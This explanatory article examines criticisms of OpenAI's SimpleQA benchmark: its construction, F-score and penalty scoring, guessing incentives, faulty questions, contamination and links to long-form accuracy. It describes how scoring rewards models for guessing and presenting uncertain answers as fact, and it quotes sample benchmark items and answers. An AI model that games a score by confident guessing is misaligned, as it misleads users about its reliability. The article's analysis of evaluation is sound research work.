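# Criticisms of SimpleQA as a measure of real-world factual reliability

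## What SimpleQA tests, and three views of its worth

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short trivia questions, each with one accepted answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published it in October 2024 to measure how often language models (the systems behind chatbots) get facts right, and whether they decline to answer questions they can't answer correctly. It soon became a standard way to count hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Many people treat a model's score as a sign of how far they can trust the model in ordinary use, but critics dispute this on several grounds.

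SimpleQA mainly tests memory. Researchers normally run it without web search, so a model has to rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from training. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up the set, kept 1,000 of its questions, and found that models with search tools answered almost all of them correctly, so a score obtained with search has little to do with recall.

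SimpleQA measures only short-form factuality, which is correctness on brief questions that ask for one fact. Much of the argument about it concerns what the result implies for long-form factuality and grounding. Long-form factuality is the correctness of the many separate claims in an extended answer, such as a biography. Grounding means keeping every claim in an answer supported by a document that the user has supplied, such as a contract to summarise.

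### How OpenAI built the question set

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method. OpenAI hired "AI trainers" to browse the web and write questions with answers and supporting links. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer, which depended largely on its wording. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered with either "Chicago" or the name of a law firm, so the writer had to ask for the city or the company. Answers also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. Every question had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that models with different training cutoffs could be compared fairly.

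Trainers then filtered the questions for difficulty, keeping a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models answered it wrongly. At first, all four were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in slightly easier questions and gave the benchmark some use for testing small models. The filter makes raw scores easy to misread. A model that misses 60% of SimpleQA does not miss 60% of what people ask it, because the trainers threw out questions that all four models could answer.

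A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the team kept the question only if the two agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. A third trainer then answered a random 1,000 of the finished questions, and the automatic marker graded 56 of the answers as wrong. Of these, 15 were the marker's mistakes and 13 were the third trainer's. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions, so the team estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. For example, two websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce had been at the same exhibition in two different years. The estimate is probably a little low, since all three trainers could have repeated the same error from a popular web page.

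The remaining questions are mostly obscure. One is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Another is about the exact day on which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold in the United States (October 23, 2018). Dates make up 32.8% of the answers, people 24.1%, numbers 15.3% and places 9.9%. Science and technology is the largest topic, with 858 questions, followed by politics and art. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and the next most common website, the fan encyclopedia Fandom, for 410.

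### Grades and scores

An autograder, a language model that marks another model's answers, compares each response with the reference answer and grades it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, while "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, as is a reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. "I don't know" counts as "not attempted", and declining to answer in this way is called abstention. The team read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with the autograder on two.

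Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *i* for incorrect and *n* for not attempted. The usual measures are then:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *n*)
- error rate = *i* / (*c* + *i* + *n*)
- accuracy among attempted questions = *c* / (*c* + *i*)
- F-score = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

OpenAI calls the error rate on SimpleQA the hallucination rate, a term that refers to different fractions in other tests. The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two parts, so a model can't get a high F-score by answering only the few questions it is sure of. But a gain in one part can offset a loss in the other. A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%, and a model that gets only 19% of all questions right but is correct on 80% of those it attempts has about the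 same score.

Wei and colleagues also describe an alternative, because the F-score still rewards a guess whenever the model is more than half sure. The alternative gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*p* for a wrong answer, and takes the average:

penalty score = (*c* − *p* × *i*) / (*c* + *i* + *n*)

With *p* = 9, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempted questions right. No model in the 2024 tests came close. The drawback, which the SimpleQA paper acknowledges, is that any choice of *p* is somewhat arbitrary.

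Two results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024 show why the choice of score matters. GPT-4o was OpenAI's general-purpose model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from Anthropic. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which is calculated from the others and gives points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Correct among attempted | F-score | Penalty score (*p* = 1) |
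|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.6 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 44.5 | 35.0 | −7.2 |

(The original table has 38.0 for GPT-4o's accuracy among attempted questions, which looks like a misprint: the counts give 38.6, and so does the F-score.)

The F-scores are less than four points apart, but the two models behaved very differently. GPT-4o answered nearly every question and got three in five wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't answer a third of the questions and made far fewer errors. GPT-4o's accuracy is nine points higher, but its penalty score is fifteen points lower. Somebody who checks every answer might reasonably prefer GPT-4o's approach, while somebody who never checks should prefer Claude's. These results are now dated. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,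 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the same 4,326 questions correctly.

### A narrow instrument, on purpose

SimpleQA's creators consider it useful because it asks only questions with one short answer, which are quick to mark. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and checking each of them is slow and open to dispute. The set is also large enough to show small differences between models. At a score of 40%, the standard error from the sample of questions is about three quarters of a percentage point. SimpleQA was also hard when it appeared, whereas leading models already scored so high on older quizzes such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions that those tests could no longer distinguish between them, a problem known as saturation.

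SimpleQA's makers mainly wanted to learn whether models "know what they know", and a quiz with definite answers suits that purpose. Wei and colleagues asked models to give a percentage confidence with each answer. Accuracy rose with confidence, which suggests that the models could gauge their own reliability to some extent, but accuracy stayed well below the confidence they stated. The team also asked a model the same question 100 times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. More frequent answers were more often right, and for o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being correct. This kind of experiment would be much harder to run on essays.

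On this view, pointing out that SimpleQA covers only short questions is not a criticism of it. The SimpleQA paper gives this as the benchmark's main limitation, and says that whether skill at short answers goes with skill at long, fact-filled ones "remains an open research question". Still, the wider reading has some basis in OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which opens by saying that models that hallucinate less are more trustworthy and suit a broader range of uses, before describing the benchmark.

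### A sound idea in need of repair

Other researchers accept SimpleQA's purpose but object to its execution. Haas and colleagues at Google argue that recall from memory deserves its own test, separate from skill at using search or supplied documents. But they say that wrong reference answers, lopsided topics and near-duplicate questions make SimpleQA a noisy measure of recall. When a score rises, it is hard to tell whether the model remembers more or just fits the quirks of this question set better. Their revised benchmark, SimpleQA Verified, cleans up the questions and changes the autograder's instructions, but keeps the three grades and the F-score.

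Kalai and colleagues, most of whom were at OpenAI, leave the questions alone and go after the scoring. Plain accuracy treats "I don't know" as a failure, so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise equal one that abstains. They think this does harm well beyond the scoreboard, because developers choose training methods and models by their headline scores. SimpleQA does record abstentions, but people often quote only its accuracy, "despite its authors' intentions". (One of those authors' acknowledgements goes to Adam Kalai, for pointing out the flaw in the F-score.)

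The proposed repair is to tell the model the penalty for an error. In the version in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the question comes with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a stated threshold. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with probability *q* of being right can then expect *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, the same penalty that Wei and colleagues used as their example, but here the model is told the penalty before it answers.

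They want this change made to the tests that developers already compete on, because another specialised hallucination test would have little influence beside them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, takes the same position and lists SimpleQA among the "simplistic evals" less than a year after its launch. The 2026 paper acknowledges one drawback: users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use.

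### The wrong kind of evidence

The third view would hold even if the questions and scoring were perfect. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) observe that a model can correctly answer a question about Einstein's date of birth, then get the date wrong in an account of his life. The error in the longer text may mean that the model never had the fact or that it failed to retrieve it there. A test of isolated questions can detect only the first kind of failure. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues object to what they see as a tacit assumption in current testing that good results on simple questions imply reliability on complex ones. They tested this assumption by asking 16 models for the same facts both singly and within longer requests.

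Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that a model good at summarising a supplied text may be poor at recalling facts, or the other way round. Practical tasks such as analysing a financial report take both general knowledge and fidelity to the document. They therefore average the scores from four tests, which cover questions about images, recall from memory, use of a search tool, and long answers based on supplied documents. The recall test is a quiz much like SimpleQA. Haas and two co-authors also signed the SimpleQA Verified paper, so the two papers do not come from opposing camps. Someone can think a short quiz is well worth repairing without treating its score as a measure of a model's overall reliability.

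Longer tests have measurement problems too, which is a fair defense of short questions. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that when claims in model-written biographies were checked against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the usual evidence, the share judged correct fell by about twenty points for methods that produce long responses, and their ranking changed. It treats both short-form and long-form scores as "mere proxies for factuality". This weakens the case for replacing SimpleQA with a long-form test as the true measure, but it doesn't show that a SimpleQA score predicts performance on longer work.

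### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement turns on three questions of fact:

- Does a higher SimpleQA score mean better knowledge? Guessing and faulty questions could distort the score, and so could contamination, which happens when a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data. The case for repair rests largely on how big these effects are.
- Do short answers predict long and document-based ones? If they predict them well, the third view loses most of its force, and SimpleQA is a cheap substitute for tests that are much more trouble to run.
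- Did better scores come with fewer errors in everyday use? Even a close match between two benchmarks would leave this open, because people bring chatbots questions that no test designer chose.

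## Whether a higher score means better knowledge

Published figures roughly indicate how much guessing, faulty questions and contamination distort SimpleQA scores, and guessing appears to have the largest effect. SimpleQA may also be approaching saturation, which the older quizzes have already reached.

### Guessing

Let *c* now be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and *a* the share that it attempts. In these terms, the F-score is:

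F = 2*c* / (1 + *a*)

Suppose the model also answers a small extra share *e* of the questions, ones that it would otherwise have declined, with a chance *q* of being right on each. On average *c* rises by *qe* and *a* rises by *e*:

new F = 2(*c* + *qe*) / (1 + *a* + *e*)

A guess raises the expected F-score exactly when its chance of being correct is greater than *c*/(1 + *a*), where *c* is the share of all questions the model answers correctly and *a* is the share it attempts. This threshold is half the model's current F-score. The usual warning, that the F-score rewards a guess when the model is more than half sure, is therefore too mild, because the threshold is that high only for a model with a perfect score. A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with a better than 20% chance of being correct, and the threshold is lower still for weaker models. Plain accuracy has no threshold,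 so even a random guess at somebody's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, raises the expected score.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The first three columns show the percentages they report, and the last two are calculated from these.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Penalty score (*p* = 1) |
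|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24.1 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 29.7 | −4 |

The o4-mini model scores two points higher on accuracy, but more than five points lower on F-score and 47 points lower when one point is deducted for each error. The accuracy figures don't show that o4-mini makes nearly three times as many errors.

The F-score ranks the more careful model first here, but it still rewards guessing. A guess raises gpt-5-thinking-mini's F-score if it has more than about a 15% chance of being right. If the model guessed on every question it now declines and got a fifth of those guesses right, its F-score would rise to 32.4%, but its error rate would rise from 26% to almost 68% and its penalty score would fall from −4 to −35. Results that Haas and colleagues report for two models on SimpleQA Verified show the same weakness in the F-score. Claude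 Opus 4 had an F-score of 28.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 28.2%, but Claude gave wrong answers to about 16% of the questions and Gemini to 69%.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers, which would reduce the incentive to guess, and to give partial credit for suitable expressions of doubt. They acknowledge that some standardised exams have long used negative marking. They also cite the 2025 AI Index report's finding that separate hallucination tests have struggled to catch on.

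Epoch AI, a research institute that runs SimpleQA Verified on many models, instead tells models to guess. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page (2026) explains that, for this reason, every model since August 2026 has been told that wrong answers carry no penalty and that it should give its best guess. Among the models that Epoch AI retested, abstentions fell from an average of 15% of questions to under 1%. This is a sensible way to compare recall, because the models no longer differ in their willingness to guess. But it no longer tests whether a model knows when to decline, which is what Kalai and colleagues want the quiz to measure. It is hard to see how a single number could serve both purposes.

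Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), from the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers in *AA-Omniscience*. An AI agent used authoritative sources to write the original set of 6,000 short questions, which covered 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models are prompted to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, per 100 questions. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models at launch.

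They also report a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. OpenAI divides wrong answers on SimpleQA by all questions. AA-Omniscience divides them by the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

A model that got 90 questions right and 10 wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in April 2026, scores well on SimpleQA Verified but has an alarming hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. DeepSeek's model card reports 57.9% for V4 Pro, against 46.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These results are for SimpleQA Verified, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the lab's technical report, lists among its tests, and not for the original SimpleQA. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models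 with V4 Pro* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 94% and an AA-Omniscience score of −10. Together, these figures imply that V4 Pro got about 43% of the questions right and 53% wrong, and hardly ever declined to answer. The 94% is therefore how often it answered wrongly when it did not answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that were false. Some of its lead over Claude on SimpleQA Verified may come from answering questions that Claude would decline, since the model card compares only the share of correct answers.

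Penalizing wrong answers doesn't make the score a measure of knowledge either. When DeepSeek updated the smaller V4 Flash in July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its AA-Omniscience score rose from −23 to −16 while its accuracy stayed at 37%. The whole gain came from fewer wrong answers, which is an improvement for users, but the model did not recall any more than before.

In the newest results, different models again lead on score and accuracy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score implies that it got 22% of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, which implies that it got about 59% right and under 5% wrong. Leaving partly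 correct answers aside, Gemini 4 Carbon is right about 93% of the time when it answers, and Claude Fable 5.1 about 76%. A low hallucination rate alone is little evidence of knowledge. In Artificial Analysis' results for the previous version, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. Kalai and colleagues explain such cases with the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge how sure it is.

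Artificial Analysis now includes the test in its headline ranking of models, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in that ranking and avoiding hallucinations 5%. With these weights, a model that gets 60% right and 4% wrong gains from one more guess only if that guess has at least about a 59% chance of being right. Under SimpleQA's F-score, the threshold for the same model would be about 37%.

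### Faulty and repeated questions

Haas and colleagues removed more than three quarters of SimpleQA's questions to make SimpleQA Verified. They tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score as they did so, and the changes give a rough idea of which of SimpleQA's faults mattered.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Only one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
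| Removal of questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Removal of questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Removal of sources that restrict AI companies' crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balancing of topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Removal of ambiguous or disputed answers, except numbers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Removal of disputed numbers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Acceptable ranges for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
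| Removal of the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Repetition accounted for about half of the removals. The original set has 119 questions about when different Colombian municipalities were founded, such as Motavita (1816), eight about the codes of regional transport offices in India, and seven about episodes of the cartoon *South Park*. Haas and colleagues suspect that the question writers had poor incentives and that individual writers produced many of these near-copies. The Colombian questions alone make up 2.7% of the test, so a model that had learned a good list of Colombian towns could gain more than three times the standard error of the whole score. But removing the repeats changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by less than a point.

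Bad answer keys had a larger effect on scores. The steps that dealt with disputed answers and numbers raised Gemini's F-score from 54.0% to 58.4%. The last 1.9 points of that gain came purely from more lenient marking. The original autograder required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, so it marked a model wrong for answering that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, when the reference answer was 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

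Haas and colleagues discarded 145 of the 1,218 questions left at that stage (12%) as ambiguous or disputed, whereas OpenAI had estimated that about 3% of its questions were faulty. The two figures are hard to compare because the team had earlier preferred to keep questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Good models tend to be marked wrong on questions with wrong answer keys, so this selection probably concentrated the faulty questions, and their share in the full set is likely to be well under 12%.

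Scores hardly moved after these changes. Across the 13 models tested on both sets, the average F-score was 0.3 points lower on SimpleQA Verified. Only four models' scores changed by a statistically significant amount: Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0, GPT-4o lost 3.5 and o4-mini gained 2.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on both sets, and the only changes in the ranking were two swaps between adjacent models.

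Haas and colleagues explain that the repairs made the test easier while the selection of hard questions made it harder, so the level average doesn't show that the faults were harmless. GPT-4o's drop may also be a product of the method, since its own failures helped to decide which questions stayed in. This explanation is less convincing for the two Claude models, though they may share blind spots with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was also one of the filters and none of the Gemini 2.5 models changed significantly. This evidence suggests that faulty and repeated questions can shift a score by a few points in either direction, which is enough to make a three-point lead doubtful but far too little to explain a twenty-point lead.

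### Contamination

If a model's training data stated that Michio Sugeno received the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award, its correct answer is legitimate, because SimpleQA is supposed to test recall of such facts. If the data included SimpleQA's own question and answer, the model's response is still marked correct, but the model may be no better at recalling similar facts. The case is less clear when a developer trains a model heavily on the kinds of trivia common in SimpleQA. The model learns real facts, but its score then overstates how much it knows about other subjects.

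SimpleQA's questions and answers are public, so contamination would be easy. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on all 4,326 questions. The agents came across copies of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, for 43 to 52 questions, or about 1%. Two of the agents got all of these questions right, roughly seven points better than on the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, and it would have added less than a tenth of a point to the overall score. The agents found the answers during the test, not in training, but the crawlers that collect training data can probably reach the same pages.

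There is little direct evidence about whether models have been trained on SimpleQA's questions. Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified, and has published a warning next to the model's results. The most convincing test would compare a model's scores on the public questions with its scores on equally hard unpublished ones, but SimpleQA has no unpublished set. SimpleQA Verified can't serve as one because it is a selection from the same public questions, so a model that had memorised the full set would do well on both.

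Artificial Analysis, like the makers of the FACTS Leaderboard, keeps some questions private. Across 86 models in October 2026, scores on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience correlated at 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower, so widespread contamination of that test is unlikely. This is mildly reassuring about developers' habits in general, but SimpleQA is better known, and because it is older, its answers have had longer to spread.

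A suspiciously sudden jump in a model's score can still reflect better knowledge. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a page that collects published results, lists DeepSeek V3.2 at 28.0%, about half of what V4 Pro later scored on SimpleQA Verified. V4 Pro is more than twice as large as V3.2, and larger models can generally store more facts. It also beat V3.2 by 11 points on AA-Omniscience, which has different questions, mainly through higher accuracy. At least part of the gain therefore looks like real knowledge, but it is unclear from these figures whether all of it is, because the tests use different scales.

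Reasoning before answering can also raise the score. NVIDIA's copy of the V4 model card lists V4 Flash at 23.1% on SimpleQA Verified when it answers immediately and 28.9% when it reasons first. The model's stored facts are the same in both cases, so the extra points come from better use of them.

The case that contamination has inflated SimpleQA scores is circumstantial. The answers are public, developers have a motive to do well, and one respected tester suspects one model. That is reason to check an unusually good result against another test of recall, but not to dismiss models' scores in general.

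### Saturation

SimpleQA is saturated only if models may search the web. With search, they get nearly perfect results on SimpleQA Verified. Han and colleagues found that search more than doubled the accuracy of Perplexity's strongest research agent on the original set, and they recommend testing such agents on benchmarks designed for difficult searches, such as OpenAI's BrowseComp.

Without search, models still fall short of a perfect score, but they have improved quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified in September 2025 with an F-score of 55.6%. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers almost every question, so its accuracy and F-score are nearly the same. DeepSeek's comparison from the spring of 2026 lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.6%. On the original SimpleQA, Wizwand ranked ERNIE 5.0,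 from the Chinese company Baidu, first as of February 2026, with 74.0%. These results all predate the current generation of models, so the best score today is probably higher.

The six models in DeepSeek's table range from 36.9% to 75.6%, so the test could still distinguish between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of nearly 18 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro is hard to attribute to guessing, since both models attempt almost every question. Faulty questions are also unlikely to explain such a large gap. In a case like this, a higher score very probably means that the model can recall more facts of the kind tested.

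Such comparisons will get harder as scores rise. Artificial Analysis had the same problem with AA-Omniscience and removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026. Most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed. SimpleQA's questions are fixed, so as the leading models approach the top, a larger share of the questions they still miss will have a wrong or disputed answer key. A model can be marked correct on those only by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

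## Whether short answers predict long and document-based answers

Even if a higher SimpleQA score means that a model recalls more facts, the model may still make mistakes when it writes a biography or summarises a contract. SimpleQA's creators left open how closely recall correlates with accuracy on such tasks. Published results suggest a moderate link between the accuracy of short and long answers from memory, and a weaker one between recall and faithfulness to a document. Most of this evidence comes from small or older models.

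### How researchers check long answers

A long answer has no single reference answer, so researchers usually split it into claims and check each one. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei et al., 2024) introduced a widely used version of this method, along with LongFact, a set of prompts that call for answers of several paragraphs.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) uses a language model to split an answer into claims. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the title, and drops claims irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query and reads the results, five times by default, then judges whether the results support the claim.

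The share of claims with support is the answer's precision. Precision alone would favour a model that wrote one safe sentence and stopped, so the method also includes a measure of recall, based on a chosen number *K* of facts that a good answer should contain. Write *s* for the number of supported claims and *m* for the number of all claims. The formulas, as *FactCorrector* (2026) sets them out, are then:

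- precision = *s* / *m*
- recall at *K* = *s* / *K*, or 1 if *s* is larger than *K*
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.80. With *K* = 64, its recall is 0.625 and its F1@K is about 0.70.

When *s* is at most *K*, F1@K simplifies to 2*s* / (*K* + *m*). This is SimpleQA's F-score with *K* in place of the number of questions and claims in place of attempts, and it rewards guessing in the same way. In this example, an extra claim raises the expected score if it has more than about a 35% chance of being true. An answer with 64 supported and 30 unsupported claims would contain three times as many errors as the example but score 0.81. The choice of *K* is also somewhat arbitrary. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces *K* with a list of relevant facts from retrieved documents and measures how many of them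 the answer covers.

SAFE also makes mistakes. According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), it agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three people check 786 claims from biographies, and SAFE matched their majority verdict 84% of the time. It took 28 minutes and about $0.49 per answer. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note that SAFE reads only search-result snippets, so it can miss evidence in a table or footnote. They tested it on more than 120 claims from answers to research questions, and it agreed with people 82% of the time on whether a source supported the content of a claim, while two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

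The checker's errors matter most when models are nearly always right. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models get only about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, far below the checker's error rate. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that leading models had a precision of only about 40% on Factory, a set of harder prompts. A model's long-form score therefore depends heavily on what people ask it to write about.

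### Answers based on a supplied document

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, test how well models answer from a supplied document. Each of their 1,719 prompts contains a document, a request such as a summary or comparison, and usually an instruction to use only the document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) and run to 32,000. A model has to find the relevant passages and avoid adding anything from memory, even if it remembers something that contradicts the document. It doesn't need to remember any facts about the subject, and Jacovi and colleagues say they don't attempt to measure recall of world knowledge.

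The test passes an answer only if the document supports every claim in it, which favours short answers. If each claim had an independent 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims would pass 90% of the time and one with 14 claims only 75%. The test therefore also fails answers that dodge the request. One of its examples is a reply that says only that a company "faced challenges in Q3" when the question was why its revenue fell.

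The marking is less reliable than SimpleQA's. Three language models marked the original version, and Cheng and colleagues replaced them with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 for the current one. The new markers matched human judgments on 76% and 72% of 320 test answers. Passing every answer would have matched on about 79%, but would have caught no unsupported answers. Cheng and colleagues chose these two models because they did best on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising good and bad answers.

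### The same facts, asked singly and together

The most direct evidence comes from SLAQ, an experiment in which Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked 16 models for the same 3,000 facts one at a time and, separately, in groups of five. They took 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them popular and half obscure, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write five questions about each, along with a longer request that covered all five.

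Nearly every model got the same result on 73–78% of the facts whether asked about them singly or in groups, either right both times or wrong both times. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most models got only 30–50% of the facts right, and two wrong answers count as a match even if they differ. A model that got 40% right singly and 35% right in groups would match on 53% by chance (0.40 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.65).

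If that model's single and group results matched on 75% of the facts, it would get 25% right both ways, 50% wrong both ways, 15% right only when asked singly and 10% right only in a group. In the group, it would get right 62.5% of the facts it got right singly and about 17% of the others. The single answer would therefore be a useful guide, but the model would still fail to produce in the group more than a third of the facts it had answered correctly on their own.

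Marking errors probably make the link look weaker than it is. Marks from the autograder, Gemini 2.5 Flash, differed from a human marker's on 8.0% of single answers and 5.2% of grouped ones. If those errors were independent, even a perfectly consistent model would appear consistent on only about 88% of facts.

Accuracy in the groups fell steadily, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the growing difficulty of handling several requests at once. But o3-mini may have tended to begin with the best-known fact about a subject, which would make the fifth question harder even if it were asked alone. Comparing the drop with accuracy on the same questions asked one at a time would separate the two explanations, but the main analysis doesn't do this.

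The team also switched off parts of four small models to see which parts each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in response to both short and long requests, the two answers relied on more similar parts than when it got the fact right in only one. This fits the idea that a longer request can disrupt a model's retrieval of a fact it has stored.

All 16 models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading chatbots. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that the match rate is an intrinsic property of modern models because it hardly varied with size, but that is a lot to infer from such a narrow range. The longer requests also listed the five facts explicitly, and the models had instructions to provide nothing else, so the task was closer to answering five SimpleQA questions in a row than to writing an essay.

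### When the model chooses its facts

In an ordinary long answer, the choice of facts is largely up to the model, so it can leave out those it would get wrong. This is why GPT-4o could get only 38% of SimpleQA's questions right and still write biographies in which more than 90% of the claims were true, by Zhao and colleagues' count.

Longer answers are harder to keep accurate. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at different lengths, and the share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains more than eight times as many errors as a 100-word one.

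One possible explanation is that early mistakes lead to later ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that accuracy in their grouped answers was 57% after four correct answers in a row and 24% after three wrong ones. But a model is more accurate on some subjects than others, which would also produce such streaks. Zhao and colleagues tested the explanation by making the first sentence of each biography false and letting GPT-4o continue. The precision of the remaining sentences barely changed (91.2%, against 90.8% with the original sentence). They concluded that precision falls mainly because the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably, since the drop was larger when it kept writing about one subject than when it covered several. If this is right, better recall should help most in long answers about obscure subjects, where those facts run out soonest.

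Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, gave 13 models both short questions and requests for longer answers, all based on Wikipedia. We used their published scores to compare the share of short questions each model answered correctly with its F1@32, which scores the longer answers on both accuracy and the number of supported facts. The correlation is 0.76, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. GPT-4o came first on both measures, and without it the correlation falls to 0.48. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but this is the best support for treating short questions as a rough guide to longer answers from memory.

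Abstention carried over less well. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the short questions but only 23% of the longer requests, and Claude 3 Sonnet declined 57% and 7%. The longer requests didn't cover the most obscure articles, which explains some of the difference. But Fan and colleagues also found that models abstained much more on short questions than in open-ended answers. A model that often says "I don't know" on SimpleQA may still include doubtful claims in an essay.

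### Recall and grounding in 15 larger models

The FACTS Leaderboard of December 2025 covers much stronger models. Its recall test, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions in the same format as SimpleQA, but on topics that many users showed interest in. One question is "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song". Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) all failed to answer.

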